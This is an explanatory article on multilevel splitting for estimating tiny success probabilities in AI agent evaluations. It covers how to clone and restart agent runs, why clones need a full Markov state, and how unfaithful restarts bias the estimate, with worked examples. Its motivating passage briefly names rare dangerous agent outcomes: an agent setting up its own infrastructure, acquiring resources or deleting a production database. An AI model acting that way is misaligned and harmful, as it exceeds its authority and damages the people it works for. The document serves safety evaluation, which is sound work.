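# The Markov state requirement for cloning and restarting AI agent runs

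## How splitting estimates a tiny success probability

Multilevel splitting is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a rare event. The analyst defines stages on the way to the event, saves each simulated run that reaches a stage, and starts several copies from the saved point, so most of the computation goes into the runs that have got furthest. In *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021) trace the idea to 1951, when Kahn and Harris applied it to particles passing through nuclear shielding and credited von Neumann with it. Researchers have rediscovered it many times since, including in work on lost data packets in telecommunications and the shapes of polymer chains.

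The same arithmetic could apply to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running programs and reading the results. For the estimate to be valid, each copy must continue with the same probabilities the original would have had from that point, so the copy must include everything about the original that affects its future. For a simulator, this usually means saving some variables to a file. It is much less clear what a copy must include when an agent acts on files, programs and outside services, and an estimate based on incomplete copies can be wrong no matter how many runs it uses.

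### Why evaluators want such small numbers

Before releasing an agent, a developer may want to know the chance that it could complete a dangerous multi-step task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent setting up its own infrastructure and acquiring resources, and notes that complete successes are rare. Even a small chance matters when there are many runs, since something that happens once in a million runs happens about a thousand times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for agents, whose rare failures might include deleting a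 production database.

The direct way to measure the chance of success is to run the agent many times and count the successes. A run is one attempt at the task, from its start until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a thousand runs give one success on average, but the probability of seeing none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Seeing none tells an evaluator rather little, since a true rate of 3 in 1,000 would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The test itself may also be at fault. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a 0% success rate over many attempts by a frontier model is most often a sign of a broken task.

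Getting a usable estimate this way takes many runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) gives the relative variance of the simple fraction of successful runs as (1 − p)/(pN), where p is the true probability and N is the number of runs. The square root of this is the typical error as a share of p. At p = 0.001, 1,000 runs give a typical error about as large as p itself, and reducing it to 10% takes roughly 100,000 runs. If each run lasts an hour, that is more than eleven years of machine time.

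### What happens in a run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main loop of OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness combines the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The context is the exact sequence of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that the model receives at a given step. The transcript is the record of messages, tool calls and results, and it may contain more or less than the model sees.

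In one harmless task, a coding agent receives a broken program. It must install a package that the program depends on, repair the program, and pass a hidden test, which the evaluators run and the agent never sees. The agent's commands execute on an isolated machine, the sandbox. Early in a run, the model requests an install command, the harness executes it, and the installer prints a message about conflicting versions. The harness appends the message to the context, and the model requests an older version. Some steps later, the package is installed. The model then requests edits to the source code, runs the tests that came with the program, edits again, and finally reports that everything works.

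Then the evaluators run the hidden test, and only its result counts. Anthropic makes the same distinction between the transcript of an attempt and its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The coding agent also leaves much in the sandbox that may not appear in its transcript, such as libraries the installer pulled in or a process still running in the background.

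Two runs from the same start can also end differently because the harness samples each response. One run may try the older version of the package at its third step, while another uses its whole budget on the newest one.

### Splitting the task into levels

Suppose the coding agent completes its task once in 1,000 runs. (The figures here are invented to keep the sums easy.) A level is a stage of progress at which the evaluators copy runs, and a level defined by a part of the task is a milestone. They choose three:

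- the program can import the package;
- the program passes the tests the agent can see;
- the program passes the hidden test.

One run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those goes on to the second, and one in ten of those passes the hidden test, so the probability of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each factor is easy to estimate separately, because a thousand attempts at a one-in-ten event yield about a hundred successes.

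The evaluators begin with 1,000 ordinary runs. After every tool call, a small checking program tries to import the package. The first time the import works, the evaluators pause the run and save a snapshot of its state. A run that ends before the import works counts as a failure. Suppose the import works in 93 runs. From each of the 93 snapshots, the evaluators start ten clones, copies that continue separately with fresh random choices. They then repeat the procedure at the next level with these 930 clones.

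| Stretch of the task | Started | Reached the next level | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning to working import | 1,000 | 93 | 0.0930 |
| Working import to visible tests | 930 | 101 | 0.1086 |
| Visible tests to hidden test | 1,010 | 88 | 0.0871 |

The product of the three fractions is 0.00088, and the true value is 0.001. Hodgson and colleagues write the estimate in an equivalent form, dividing the number of final successes by the product of the number of initial runs and the number of copies made at each level. Here that is 88/(1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.00088. The 88 successes are real, but the evaluators created most of the opportunities for them by copying runs, so the estimate has to divide by the number of copies.

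Ten copies per snapshot suit a level that one run in ten reaches, because they keep the number of runs roughly steady. With three copies, the 1,000 initial runs would lead to about 300 clones and then 90, and only about nine of those would pass the hidden test. With thirty copies, the evaluators would have to run about 3,000 clones and then 9,000. A common variant avoids choosing a number of copies by fixing the total per level, say at 1,000, and drawing the starting points at random from the saved snapshots, with repetition.

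Multiplying the fractions only works if every successful run crosses every level. If the agent could rewrite the program to work without the package, some runs would pass the hidden test without crossing the first level, and the product would leave them out. The evaluators would then have to redefine that level.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which the relative variance of the estimate is the sum, over the levels, of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM), where pₖ is the chance of passing level k and M is the number of runs started there. For three levels with pₖ = 0.1 and 1,000 runs at each, the relative variance is 0.027, which corresponds to a typical error of about 16%. Direct sampling would need about 37,000 complete runs to reach the same accuracy, while splitting needs about 3,000 starts, two thirds of which begin partway through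 the task.

That comparison is generous because the approximation ignores the dependence between clones of the same parent. If only 5 of the 93 installations were clean, and the other 88 left an incompatible library that caused problems only in the hidden test, nearly all the final successes would descend from those five runs. A second batch that happened to contain two clean installations, or nine, would give a very different estimate.

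### Levels chosen from the runs

Evaluators often don't know in advance where the difficult stretches are, so they can use adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets its levels from the runs themselves. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version in which every run continues to its end and the algorithm records its peak, the highest value it reached on some score of progress. The algorithm discards the runs with the lowest peaks and replaces each with a copy of a better run, up to the level that the discarded runs failed to pass. It then continues each copy with independent random numbers. The algorithm repeats this procedure until the lowest peak is beyond the target.

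The algorithm determines where a copy should begin only after the original run has passed that point, so evaluators testing an agent would have to save snapshots throughout the run, perhaps after every tool call. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem. It also picks its thresholds from observed scores, but it varies the duplicates by random proposals that it accepts or rejects, and has no half-finished run to resume.

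The adaptive version also needs a score that rises before the event happens. Yang and colleagues observe that an outcome such as whether an agent deleted important data may come only as a yes or no, so it can't rank unfinished runs. The ideal score would be the chance of eventual success from each point, but computing it requires solving the original estimation problem. Fixed milestones are cruder, but an evaluator can check whether a run has reached them.

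### Bias and variance

An estimate is unbiased if it is correct on average over repetitions of the whole procedure. The batch above gave 0.00088, and another might give 0.0012. Variance measures that scatter, and more runs reduce it. Bias is the difference between the average result and the truth, and a larger batch made the same way generally doesn't remove the bias caused by faulty copying. If the coding agent's clones had lost something in the copying, so that one in twenty reached the second level instead of one in ten, the estimates would cluster around 0.0005, and using ten times as many clones would only make them cluster more tightly around that value.

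Amrein and Künsch proved in 2011 that splitting with fixed levels is unbiased under certain conditions. Bréhier and colleagues prove the same for a broad class of adaptive versions, whatever the score and the number of runs. In their experiments, however, confidence intervals from different scores sometimes didn't overlap when they repeated the algorithm too few times, even though every estimator was unbiased. Two small splitting experiments may therefore disagree even when both are sound.

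Bias can also come from the rule for when to stop sampling. López keeps starting runs at each level until enough of them have succeeded. The results therefore influence when sampling stops, which causes a minor bias that López accepts. Higher targets for the number of runs and successes keep this bias small, but they don't correct the bias from clones that start from the wrong state.

### What a simulator saves

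The proofs assume that the copying starts from a Markov state. A description of the present is a Markov state if, given that description, knowing more about the past would not change the probabilities of what follows.

Whether a description qualifies as a Markov state depends on the event being estimated. López simulates a wireless network and counts a failure only when the delay stays above a critical threshold for a whole grace period. Two simulated networks can have the same current backlog and capacity but different chances of failure, because one has been over the threshold for nine steps and the other for one. López therefore adds a counter of consecutive steps over the threshold, so that the state includes the relevant history.

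A level usually doesn't describe a run fully enough to serve as its Markov state. Hodgson and colleagues note that the progress score is not generally a Markov process, even when the full state is. For example, we can know that the coding agent's program can import the package without knowing which version the agent installed or how much of its budget remains.

López and Azarbahram instruct users to store a checkpoint "including all simulator state required for restarting" when a simulator run reaches a level. The simulator must be able to pause and resume from its current state. After a restart, it must also be able to generate the future from fresh randomness, independently for each copy. In their notation, the next state is a function of only the current state and a new random input. They think the vast majority of simulators used to study communication networks meet both requirements.

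"All state required" describes the purpose of the saved data but not its contents, which someone who knows the program has to specify. Simulation software usually has such a person. *Towards Transparent Checkpointing with AI-driven Code Generation* (2026) lists what LAMMPS, a program for simulating atoms, has to save: the atoms, the bonds and angles that link them, and the counters and random-number state of each optional module. *ODAT-SE* (2026), a framework for working back from data to unknown parameters, saves its current points, weights, counters and random-number generator to a file. But it does not save an external simulator that the calculation calls, and it relies on the user to keep the solver's configuration and the reference data unchanged.

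An agent depends on outside parts of this kind at almost every step. *Relic* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, restores a recorded world state, the environment's seeded randomness and a stored collection of search results, then makes new calls to the model's provider. The file for the coding agent would have to contain the context, the harness's variables, the files in the sandbox and any process still running there. The installer also downloads from a public package index, which the evaluators cannot save with the rest and which can change between the snapshot and the clone's next command.

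## What the unbiasedness proof requires of a restart

The missing package index may bias the evaluators' estimate, depending on which properties of a copy the unbiasedness proof uses. The proof for a single level takes only a few lines.

### The proof for one level

The evaluators start N runs, and some of them reach the level, which here is a working import. Let S be the state of a run when it first reaches the level, meaning everything at that moment that affects the probabilities of what follows. If the agent may install something else later, S includes the contents of the package index. Let V(s) be the probability that a run in state s completes the task. The evaluators start m clones from every run that reaches the level. Their estimate is the number of successful clones divided by N × m.

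Let q be the chance that a run reaches the level. Every successful run has to cross it, and a run that arrives in state S then succeeds with probability V(S). The true probability of success is therefore

p = q × E[V(S)],

where E[V(S)] is the average of V over the states in which runs arrive.

A clone starts in the same state S and continues as the original would have, so it also succeeds with probability V(S). The m clones of one arrival produce m × V(S) successes on average. One initial run therefore produces q × m × E[V(S)] = m × p successes on average, and N initial runs produce N × m × p, which gives p when divided by N × m.

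Suppose again that one run in ten gets the import working, and that one in twenty of those has a clean installation. (These figures are also invented.) A run with a clean installation passes the hidden test with probability 0.2, and a run with a flawed one never passes, so p = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. Out of 1,000 runs, about 100 get the import working, and five of those have a clean installation. Making ten clones of each of the 100 runs gives 50 clones with a clean installation, of which ten pass. The estimate is 10/(1,000 × 10) = 0.001, which equals p.

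The proof does not require clones to be independent, because it adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are related. Suppose the evaluators gave all ten clones of a parent the same random numbers, so that they all behaved identically. Each clean parent would then produce ten successes with probability 0.2 and otherwise none. The average would still be two successes, as with independent clones, although the estimates would vary much more.

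The proof uses the fact that each clone, taken by itself, succeeds with probability V(S). Hodgson and colleagues rely on the same fact in their proof for several levels. All they need to know about a given parent's descendants is that each has the same marginal law, meaning the same probabilities when considered alone.

### Several levels

With two rounds of ten copies, 1,000 initial runs have 100,000 possible lines of descent. For example, one line goes from run 417 to its third clone, then to that clone's eighth clone. A line that doesn't reach a level counts as a failure. A restart is faithful if, given the run's past, its future has the same probabilities as it would have had without the interruption. If every restart is faithful, each line succeeds with probability p, as an ordinary run does. The expected number of successful lines is then 100,000 × p, so dividing the number of successful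 lines by 100,000 gives an unbiased estimate of p.

*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) does this calculation by entry state, for a process that can enter each level at a finite number of points. The expected number of arrivals at any one point of the second level is the number of initial runs, times the number of copies, times the chance that an ordinary run enters the level at that point. Copying therefore multiplies the expected numbers of clean and flawed arrivals by the same factor, which keeps their proportions the same. The number of runs expected to reach the next level depends on those proportions as well as on the total number of arrivals, so a restart that turned some clean installations into flawed ones would bias the estimate even if the evaluators counted every arrival correctly.

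The average also has to include batches in which no run reaches some level, for which Hodgson and colleagues' algorithm returns an estimate of zero. If evaluators discarded these batches and tried again until one reached every level, they would average only the luckier batches, and their result would be too high.

### The general theorem

If the evaluators choose the levels from the runs, the number of copies of one run depends on how the others do, so the evaluators can't number the lines of descent in advance. Bréhier and colleagues cover this case with a more general theorem. The theorem centers on a resampling kernel, which is a rule that takes a path and a level z and produces a new random path. For a Markov chain, the rule copies the path up to and including the first step at which the score exceeds z, then draws every later step afresh from the chain's probabilities. If the path never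 exceeds z, the rule returns it unchanged.

The theorem has three assumptions. Under Assumption 1, which is mostly technical, a very small increase in the level leaves the rule almost unchanged, and a "copy" made at the lowest possible level is a new run.

Assumption 2 is the one that bears on restarts. The algorithm keeps some record of each path up to its first crossing of z, and the assumption requires the resampling kernel to be the conditional law of the path given that record. In other words, a copy's future must have the same distribution as the futures of all runs that share its record. This must also hold for paths that the kernel itself produced, so that copies of copies have the correct distribution too.

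Under Assumption 3, the algorithm's choice of level, the number of copies and its decision to stop may depend only on what the paths did up to the current level.

A Markov chain satisfies Assumption 2 through the strong Markov property. The ordinary Markov property says that once we know the state at a fixed step, such as the fiftieth, the past doesn't help predict the future. The strong version extends this to a step chosen at random, such as the first crossing of a level, as long as we can tell when the step has occurred without looking ahead. Every Markov chain that moves in discrete steps has the strong property. An agent also acts in discrete steps, so the open question is whether the snapshot of its run contains a Markov state.

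Under these assumptions, Bréhier and colleagues show that the weighted average over all the paths is an unbiased estimate of the expected value of any bounded quantity computed from a path. The evaluators could therefore use one batch to estimate both the chance that the agent passes the hidden test and the chance that it installs an older version of the package and then passes. The theorem does not cover the share of successes that used the older version, because that share is a ratio of the two estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased.

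The proof is about the expected value of the final weighted average, given everything on record up to the current level. Bréhier and colleagues show that this expected value is a martingale, meaning that it may go up or down in any round but stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Two steps in each round could break this property. The first is choosing which paths to copy, and the algorithm compensates by dividing each path's weight by its expected number of descendants. The second is replacing a parent's future with a new one, which doesn't change the average because, under Assumption 2, the old and new futures have the same probabilities given the record. The algorithm then stops after a number of rounds that depends on the results. By Doob's optional stopping theorem, this doesn't change the average if the stopping rule uses only the results so far and certain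 other conditions hold, which they do for the standard adaptive algorithm.

Unlike the one-level argument, this proof uses independence between clones. Each new level depends on the whole group of paths, so if one clone's early steps contained information about another's later steps, the choice of level could depend on those later steps. Dependence between clones adds only variance when the levels and the number of copies are fixed, but the theorem does not cover such dependence in the adaptive version.

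A poor progress score does not bias the estimate, because the score determines only where runs are copied, not how the copies continue. It only has to be above the final threshold at every point in the target. The theorem also allows extra copies of paths that look valuable for some other reason. If evaluators could detect a clean installation when a run reaches the level, they could make thirty clones of each run with a clean installation and three of each run with a flawed one, provided they adjusted the weights to match.

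### A test with mistaken ties

Bréhier and colleagues also tested what happens when the copies continue correctly but the algorithm mishandles ties. They simulated a particle that drifts downward along a line while random kicks move it up and down. The particle starts at 1, and a run succeeds if the particle passes 1.9 before it falls below 0.1. Because the particle moves in discrete jumps, a copy can start at its parent's highest point and never rise above it, which leaves the two paths tied with the same peak.

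The correct algorithm discards every path that ties for the lowest peak. The table compares it with two faulty versions, using averages over six million repetitions with 100 paths each, for two settings of the random kicks. The first faulty version discards only a preset number of paths and keeps any others that tied. The second does the same, and also lets a copy start from a point whose score equals the current level rather than exceeding it.

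| Version | Average estimate, likelier event | Average estimate, rarer event |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.597 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.205 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Leaves some tied paths in place | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.40 × 10⁻¹² |
| Also copies from points at the level | 3.257 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The first faulty version's estimate is too low by a factor of about two for the more likely event and about 86 for the rarer one. Both faulty versions run more rounds than they should, and each round multiplies the estimate by a number below one.

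In this simulation the bias disappears as the time step shrinks, because ties become rare. Evaluators can't make ties rare this way with an agent, because a score such as the number of visible tests passed has only a few possible values. Ties between runs would be common, and evaluators who used the adaptive method would have to handle them exactly as the theorem specifies. Fixed milestones avoid this problem.

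### Processes with memory

An agent's next action may depend on everything it has read since the start, so a run may not be a Markov chain. Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008), in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*, showed that such memory introduces no bias if each copy inherits its parent's history. Their method, a relative of splitting, runs many paths side by side, stops them at regular intervals, copies those in thinly populated regions and removes some from crowded ones. Each path has a weight. When a path is copied, its weight is divided among the copies, and when a path is removed, its weight is added to a survivor's.

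The argument starts from the probability of a whole path, which is the probability of its starting point times the probability of each step given everything before it. Suppose the method copies a path after step n, together with its history. The factors up to step n describe what has already happened, and the later factors are the same for the copy as for the parent. So if the weighted collection of paths was right at step n, it stays right at every later step. The whole history serves as the state, so the state includes everything about the past.

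They tested this on a walk in which each step depends on all the earlier ones. A walker on a square grid moves at random to one of the neighbouring squares it has visited least often. It starts one column from a wall on its left and fifteen columns from a wall on its right, and it succeeds if it reaches the right wall first. Brute-force simulation gave a success rate of 10.854 ± 0.004%, and the method with copying gave 10.865 ± 0.015%, which agree within their errors. This is a good check on bias because brute force can measure such a common event precisely, though it doesn't show how well the method handles tiny probabilities. If a clone started on the right square without the list of squares its parent had visited, it would choose its steps differently, and the proof would no longer guarantee an unbiased result.

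In another test, random pushes drove a particle between two valleys. Each push was correlated with earlier ones, so the particle's position alone was not a Markov state. Zhang and colleagues varied how long the correlation lasted, from one time step to a hundred, and in each case the crossing times matched those from brute-force simulation.

The correct way to continue a run can also depend on how much of it remains. Bréhier and colleagues apply their framework to a random walk that must return to zero after a fixed number of steps. How such a walk should continue depends on both its position and the number of steps left, because a walker far from zero with little time has to head back. Similarly, if an agent with a budget of fifty tool calls reaches the level on its fortieth call, a clone given a fresh budget of fifty would have forty more calls than the original had left.

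The agent's memory is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but a clone has to inherit the full history of the run, including the effects on the sandbox that the transcript leaves out.

### What a restart may change

A perfect copy of the state satisfies Assumption 2, but so do some imperfect ones. Divide the state into K, the part that the clone keeps, and U, a hidden variable that the saved record does not contain. The evaluators can't copy U, so the clone starts with some other value U′. Suppose they draw U′ at random from the law of U given K and given that the run reached the level. Then the pair (K, U′) has the same distribution as the pair (K, U), and so

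E[V(K, U′)] = E[V(K, U)].

The right-hand side is the average success probability of the original arrivals, so the estimate is still unbiased. A particular clone may be more or less likely to succeed than its parent, but these differences average to zero.

Suppose the system assigns each run to one of two package servers at the start, and the snapshot does not record which. One run in five gets the newer server. The import eventually works in 25% of runs on the newer server and 6.25% of runs on the older one, or 10% overall. Runs on the newer server therefore make up half of those that reach the level, although they were only a fifth of those that started. If nothing else the clone keeps indicates which server the run used, the evaluators can assign each clone to the newer server with probability one half. If they instead assign servers as the system does for a new run, only one clone in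 five gets the newer server. This is the wrong distribution, because reaching the level is evidence about which server the run used. The next section works out how large such an error can be.

The evaluators must also account for everything else the clone keeps. If the installer's output differs between the two servers and is in the context, the context determines which server the run is on. A clone on the other server would have read messages that that server never sends, which could not happen in an ordinary run.

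Drawing from the right conditional law requires knowing it, and for an agent the evaluators rarely will. In a few cases there is a way around this:

- Bréhier and colleagues describe a variant that copies a path only up to the step before the crossing. It then draws the next step repeatedly until one of the draws crosses the level, and continues from there. For the coding agent, this would mean resuming just before the command that fixed the import and trying new continuations of one step until one of them fixed it. The result is a correct draw of whatever that step created, including parts nobody recorded. It still requires a faithful restart from the earlier point, and many attempts if the crossing was unlikely.
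- *Marginalization for rare event simulation in switching diffusions* (2014) deals with a moving point whose behaviour depends on a mode that switches from time to time. The position and the mode at successive level crossings form a Markov chain, but so do the position and a probability distribution over the modes. A simulation can therefore carry the probabilities along in place of an actual mode.
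- In the most extreme case, the algorithm keeps nothing except the fact that the run passed the level. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, replace each discarded sample with a completely new one from the law of samples above the level, and prove that the estimate is unbiased. They call exact draws of this kind generally unrealistic. The usual substitute is to alter existing samples in many small random steps, which introduces a bias that vanishes only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

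In all these cases, a restart kernel R, which may be random, turns the state a run reached into the state its clone starts from. With one level, the estimate is unbiased exactly when the average of V over the states that R produces equals the average of V over the states in which runs arrived. An unfaithful restart could meet this condition by luck, if it raised V for some clones exactly as much as it lowered V for others. But evaluators would need to know V to confirm this, and if they knew V they would not need the estimate. The conditional-law requirement is stricter, but it guarantees the right average whatever V is.

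### Where a run may branch

The strong Markov property holds only at moments that we can recognise without knowing what comes next. For example, suppose a run consists of two coin tosses and succeeds if both are heads, which has probability 1/4. Evaluators copy every run whose first toss is heads and toss again for each clone. Half the runs qualify and half of their clones succeed, which gives the correct estimate of 1/4.

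Now suppose they look at both tosses and copy each run from its last head, perhaps because the run still seemed to be going well there. A run with two heads is already complete, so all its copies succeed. A run with heads and then tails restarts after the first toss, and half of its clones succeed. The other two kinds of run produce no successes. The estimate averages 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, although each clone's second toss was fair. It is too high because runs that failed after a first head get another try, while runs that succeeded still count as successes. Nobody could apply this rule after the first toss, because whether a head is the last one depends on the second.

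Evaluators would make the same mistake if they read the transcript of a failed run, found the command that went wrong and restarted the agent just before it. Such restarts can be a good way to find out what an agent might have done, but the fraction that succeed is not an unbiased estimate of anything about ordinary runs.

Adaptive splitting follows this rule even though it lets every run finish before it chooses a level, because it uses little of what it has seen. Suppose the algorithm sets the level at the tenth-lowest peak. To check whether that level is at most z, we only need to know whether at least ten runs never exceeded z, and we could find this out by watching each run only until it first exceeded z. Bréhier and colleagues call a level with this property a stopping level, and describe the requirement as fundamental to unbiasedness. The algorithm then branches each selected run at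 its first crossing of the level, which we could also have recognised at the time, so what the run did afterwards doesn't affect where its copies begin.

### Crossings without an exact time

The evaluators may not know exactly when a run crossed a level. Hodgson and colleagues study this problem for processes that move continuously, such as a particle in a fluid. A simulation usually computes the particle's position only at separate moments, so the particle can cross a level and return undetected between two of them. This biases the estimate by an amount that is hard to determine. To detect these crossings, they enclose the path in a chain of small regions certain to contain it, then shrink the regions until it is clear whether the path crossed the level. The method still doesn't give the exact time or position of a crossing.

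They therefore make the copies later, at the end of the stretch of simulation in which the crossing became certain, and prove that the estimate remains unbiased. We can imagine that the copies were made at the true crossing but moved identically until the later moment, and independently after it. Each copy, taken alone, still behaves like an ordinary run, which is enough for the proof because the mean doesn't depend on the copies being independent. A long delay increases the variance, since the copies have less time to diverge.

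Determining crossings with certainty can take little computing time or a great deal. In a one-dimensional test with a true probability of about 2.6 in a billion, the exact method took about 19 seconds per estimate, while an ordinary simulation with the finest time step took 157 seconds. In a two-dimensional test, the exact method took 534 minutes, while the ordinary simulations took less than two minutes.

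So the program checking the coding agent doesn't need to catch the exact moment the import starts to work. The evaluators can let the current tool call finish and then take the snapshot, but they have to count as if the clones had existed since the crossing. If the agent goes from a broken import to passing the visible tests within a single call, it has crossed two levels, and the evaluators should start 10 × 10 = 100 clones. With longer gaps between checks, a run might fix the import and finish the whole task before any snapshot. With one level and ten clones per arrival, that run counts as ten successes, because ten identical clones would all have succeeded.

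## How an unfaithful restart biases the estimate

Suppose the evaluators can't choose a clone's package server, and the system assigns one as it would for a new run. One new run in five gets the newer server, but half of the runs that get the import working are on it. A run with a working import passes the hidden test with probability 0.02 on the newer server and never passes on the older one. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) If one run in ten gets the import working, the true probability of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001. But only one clone in five is on the newer server, so the estimate averages 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

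If only runs on the older server could succeed, again with probability 0.02, the true probability would still be 0.001, but the estimate would average 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0016. The same fault can therefore make the estimate too low or too high, depending on how the lost information affects the rest of the run.

### What the estimate measures instead

With unfaithful restarts, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of p_R, the success rate of a run that is interrupted at every level, instead of p. In this interrupted process, the evaluators make no copies. At each level they stop the run, save it, restart it from whatever state the restart kernel produces, and let it continue. Every line of descent in splitting with the same restarts goes through the same interruptions, so the estimate's expected value is p_R, by the same argument that gave p for faithful restarts.

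All ten clones of a parent inherit any damage that happens while the evaluators save its snapshot, but damage that happens while they restore the snapshot may differ between clones. Sharing the damage affects only the variance of the estimate, as with shared random numbers.

A confidence interval calculated from the batch is likewise an interval for p_R. In the first server example, the interval from a large enough batch would usually exclude the true value of 0.001.

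### The error, one level at a time

We can calculate p_R − p by switching on the restarts one level at a time. We derived the formula below ourselves rather than taking it from a published theorem about splitting, but closely related formulas exist in reinforcement learning and the theory of particle methods.

Let m be the number of levels at which the evaluators restart runs. For the coding agent m is 2, because nothing restarts after the hidden test. Let cₖ be the success rate of a process that restarts at levels 1 to k and then continues without interruption. Then c₀ = p, cₘ = p_R, and

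p_R − p = (c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₘ − cₘ₋₁).

Take one of these differences, cₖ − cₖ₋₁. The two processes behave identically until they reach level k in some state Sₖ. One of them continues from there and succeeds with probability V(Sₖ). The other restarts first. Write (RₖV)(s) for the average of V over the states that the restart kernel Rₖ produces from state s. After its restart, the second process succeeds with probability (RₖV)(Sₖ). Adding up the differences gives

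p_R − p = Σₖ E[(RₖV)(Sₖ) − V(Sₖ); level k reached].

The k-th term is an average over all runs, with runs that never reach level k counted as zero. The runs in this term have already gone through the restarts at levels 1 to k − 1.

Suppose, as before, that a run has a 10% chance of reaching the first level, a 10% chance of reaching the second level from there, and a 10% chance of then passing the hidden test, so p = 0.001. The restart at the first level loses some of the agent's notes, so only 8% of clones reach the second level instead of 10%. The restart at the second level gives each clone a few extra tool calls, which raises the chance of passing the hidden test from 10% to 11%.

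- At the first level, V falls on average from 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008. One run in ten gets there, so this term is 0.1 × (−0.002) = −0.0002.
- At the second level, V rises from 0.10 to 0.11. The chance of getting there is now 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, so this term is 0.008 × 0.01 = +0.00008.

The total is −0.00012, which makes p_R = 0.00088. The first batch of 1,000 runs, with faithful restarts, also gave 0.00088, but only by chance. The evaluators can't tell scatter from bias with only one result.

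The relative changes multiply, so factors of 0.8 and 1.1 combine to 0.88. A restart that cuts the remaining chance of success by a fifth lowers the estimate by a fifth, whether it comes early or late in the task.

An unfaithful restart may lower V without lowering the chance of reaching the next level. If the first restart turned half of the clean installations into flawed ones, which fail only in the hidden test, the usual share of clones would still pass the visible tests, but the estimate of p would be half the true value.

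### Related results

In reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma compares the reward one policy earns in two environments with slightly different transition probabilities. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. For restarts, the two environments are the interrupted and the uninterrupted process, the policy is the agent, and the only reward comes from completing the task.

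*Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states the lemma as an exact equation for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come. The equation averages the effect of switching transition probabilities at the states one process visits, measuring that effect with the other process's value function. The formula for p_R − p has the same structure, where the states come from the interrupted process and V comes from the uninterrupted one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also splits the difference into errors at each layer of the decision process, which is closer to a task with a fixed number of levels.

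Particle methods, like splitting, copy some simulated points and discard others. Del Moral and Gerber (2026), in *A perturbation theory for Feynman–Kac models and their particle interpretations*, start from a similar sum, in which each term carries one step's error forward to the present. They prove that, under certain conditions, the total error at any later time is at most a constant times Δ log(1 + 1/Δ), where Δ is the largest error in any one step. This bound doesn't grow with the number of steps.

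The theorem offers only limited reassurance for splitting, because it concerns the mix of states among the surviving points, while splitting estimates the tiny probability of surviving at all. Suppose the first restart crashes a fifth of the clones at random. The remaining clones have the right mix of clean and flawed installations, and every later fraction is correct. The estimate is still 20% too low, because it is the product of all the fractions and the first one is 20% too low.

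### A hidden variable drawn again

The bias is easy to calculate for a hidden variable Z that stays the same throughout a run, such as the package server. Given Z, a run reaches the level with probability p₁(Z) and, once there, completes the task with probability p₂(Z). The true success rate is E[p₁(Z) p₂(Z)].

If each clone gets a new value of Z, drawn as for a new run, the clone's value has nothing to do with its parent's. The estimate then averages E[p₁(Z)] × E[p₂(Z)], and the difference is the covariance of the two probabilities:

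p − p_R = Cov(p₁(Z), p₂(Z)).

Suppose Z has two equally likely values. With the good value, a run reaches the level with probability 0.2 and then completes the task with probability 0.3. With the bad value, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. The true probability of completing the task is (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.01)/2 = 0.0301. The estimate averages 0.11 × 0.155 = 0.0171, a little over half the true probability.

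The difference arises because reaching the level is evidence that a run has the good value of Z, and drawing Z again discards that evidence. Of 2,000 runs, 1,000 with each value, about 200 with the good value reach the level but only 20 with the bad value do, so 91% of the runs at the level have the good value. Without a restart, these 220 runs would produce about 60 successes. If the evaluators restart each run once and draw Z again, about 110 runs have each value, and the total falls to about 34 successes.

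The covariance is positive when whatever helps a run reach the level also helps it afterwards. It can be negative if, for example, Z records whether the agent forced the newest version of the package to install, which might get the import working quickly but break something that the hidden test checks. If we swap the two values of p₂ in the example, the true value becomes (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.3)/2 = 0.004, but the estimate still averages 0.0171, more than four times the true value. The overall pass rates for the two stretches are 0.11 and 0.155 in both cases, so the evaluators can't tell from these rates whether the estimate is too high or too low.

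A restart might also give every clone the same value of Z, for instance by always connecting clones to the same server. In the original example, the estimate would then average 0.11 × 0.3 = 0.033 with the good value, which is close to the truth, and 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.0011 with the bad value, which is about 27 times too low.

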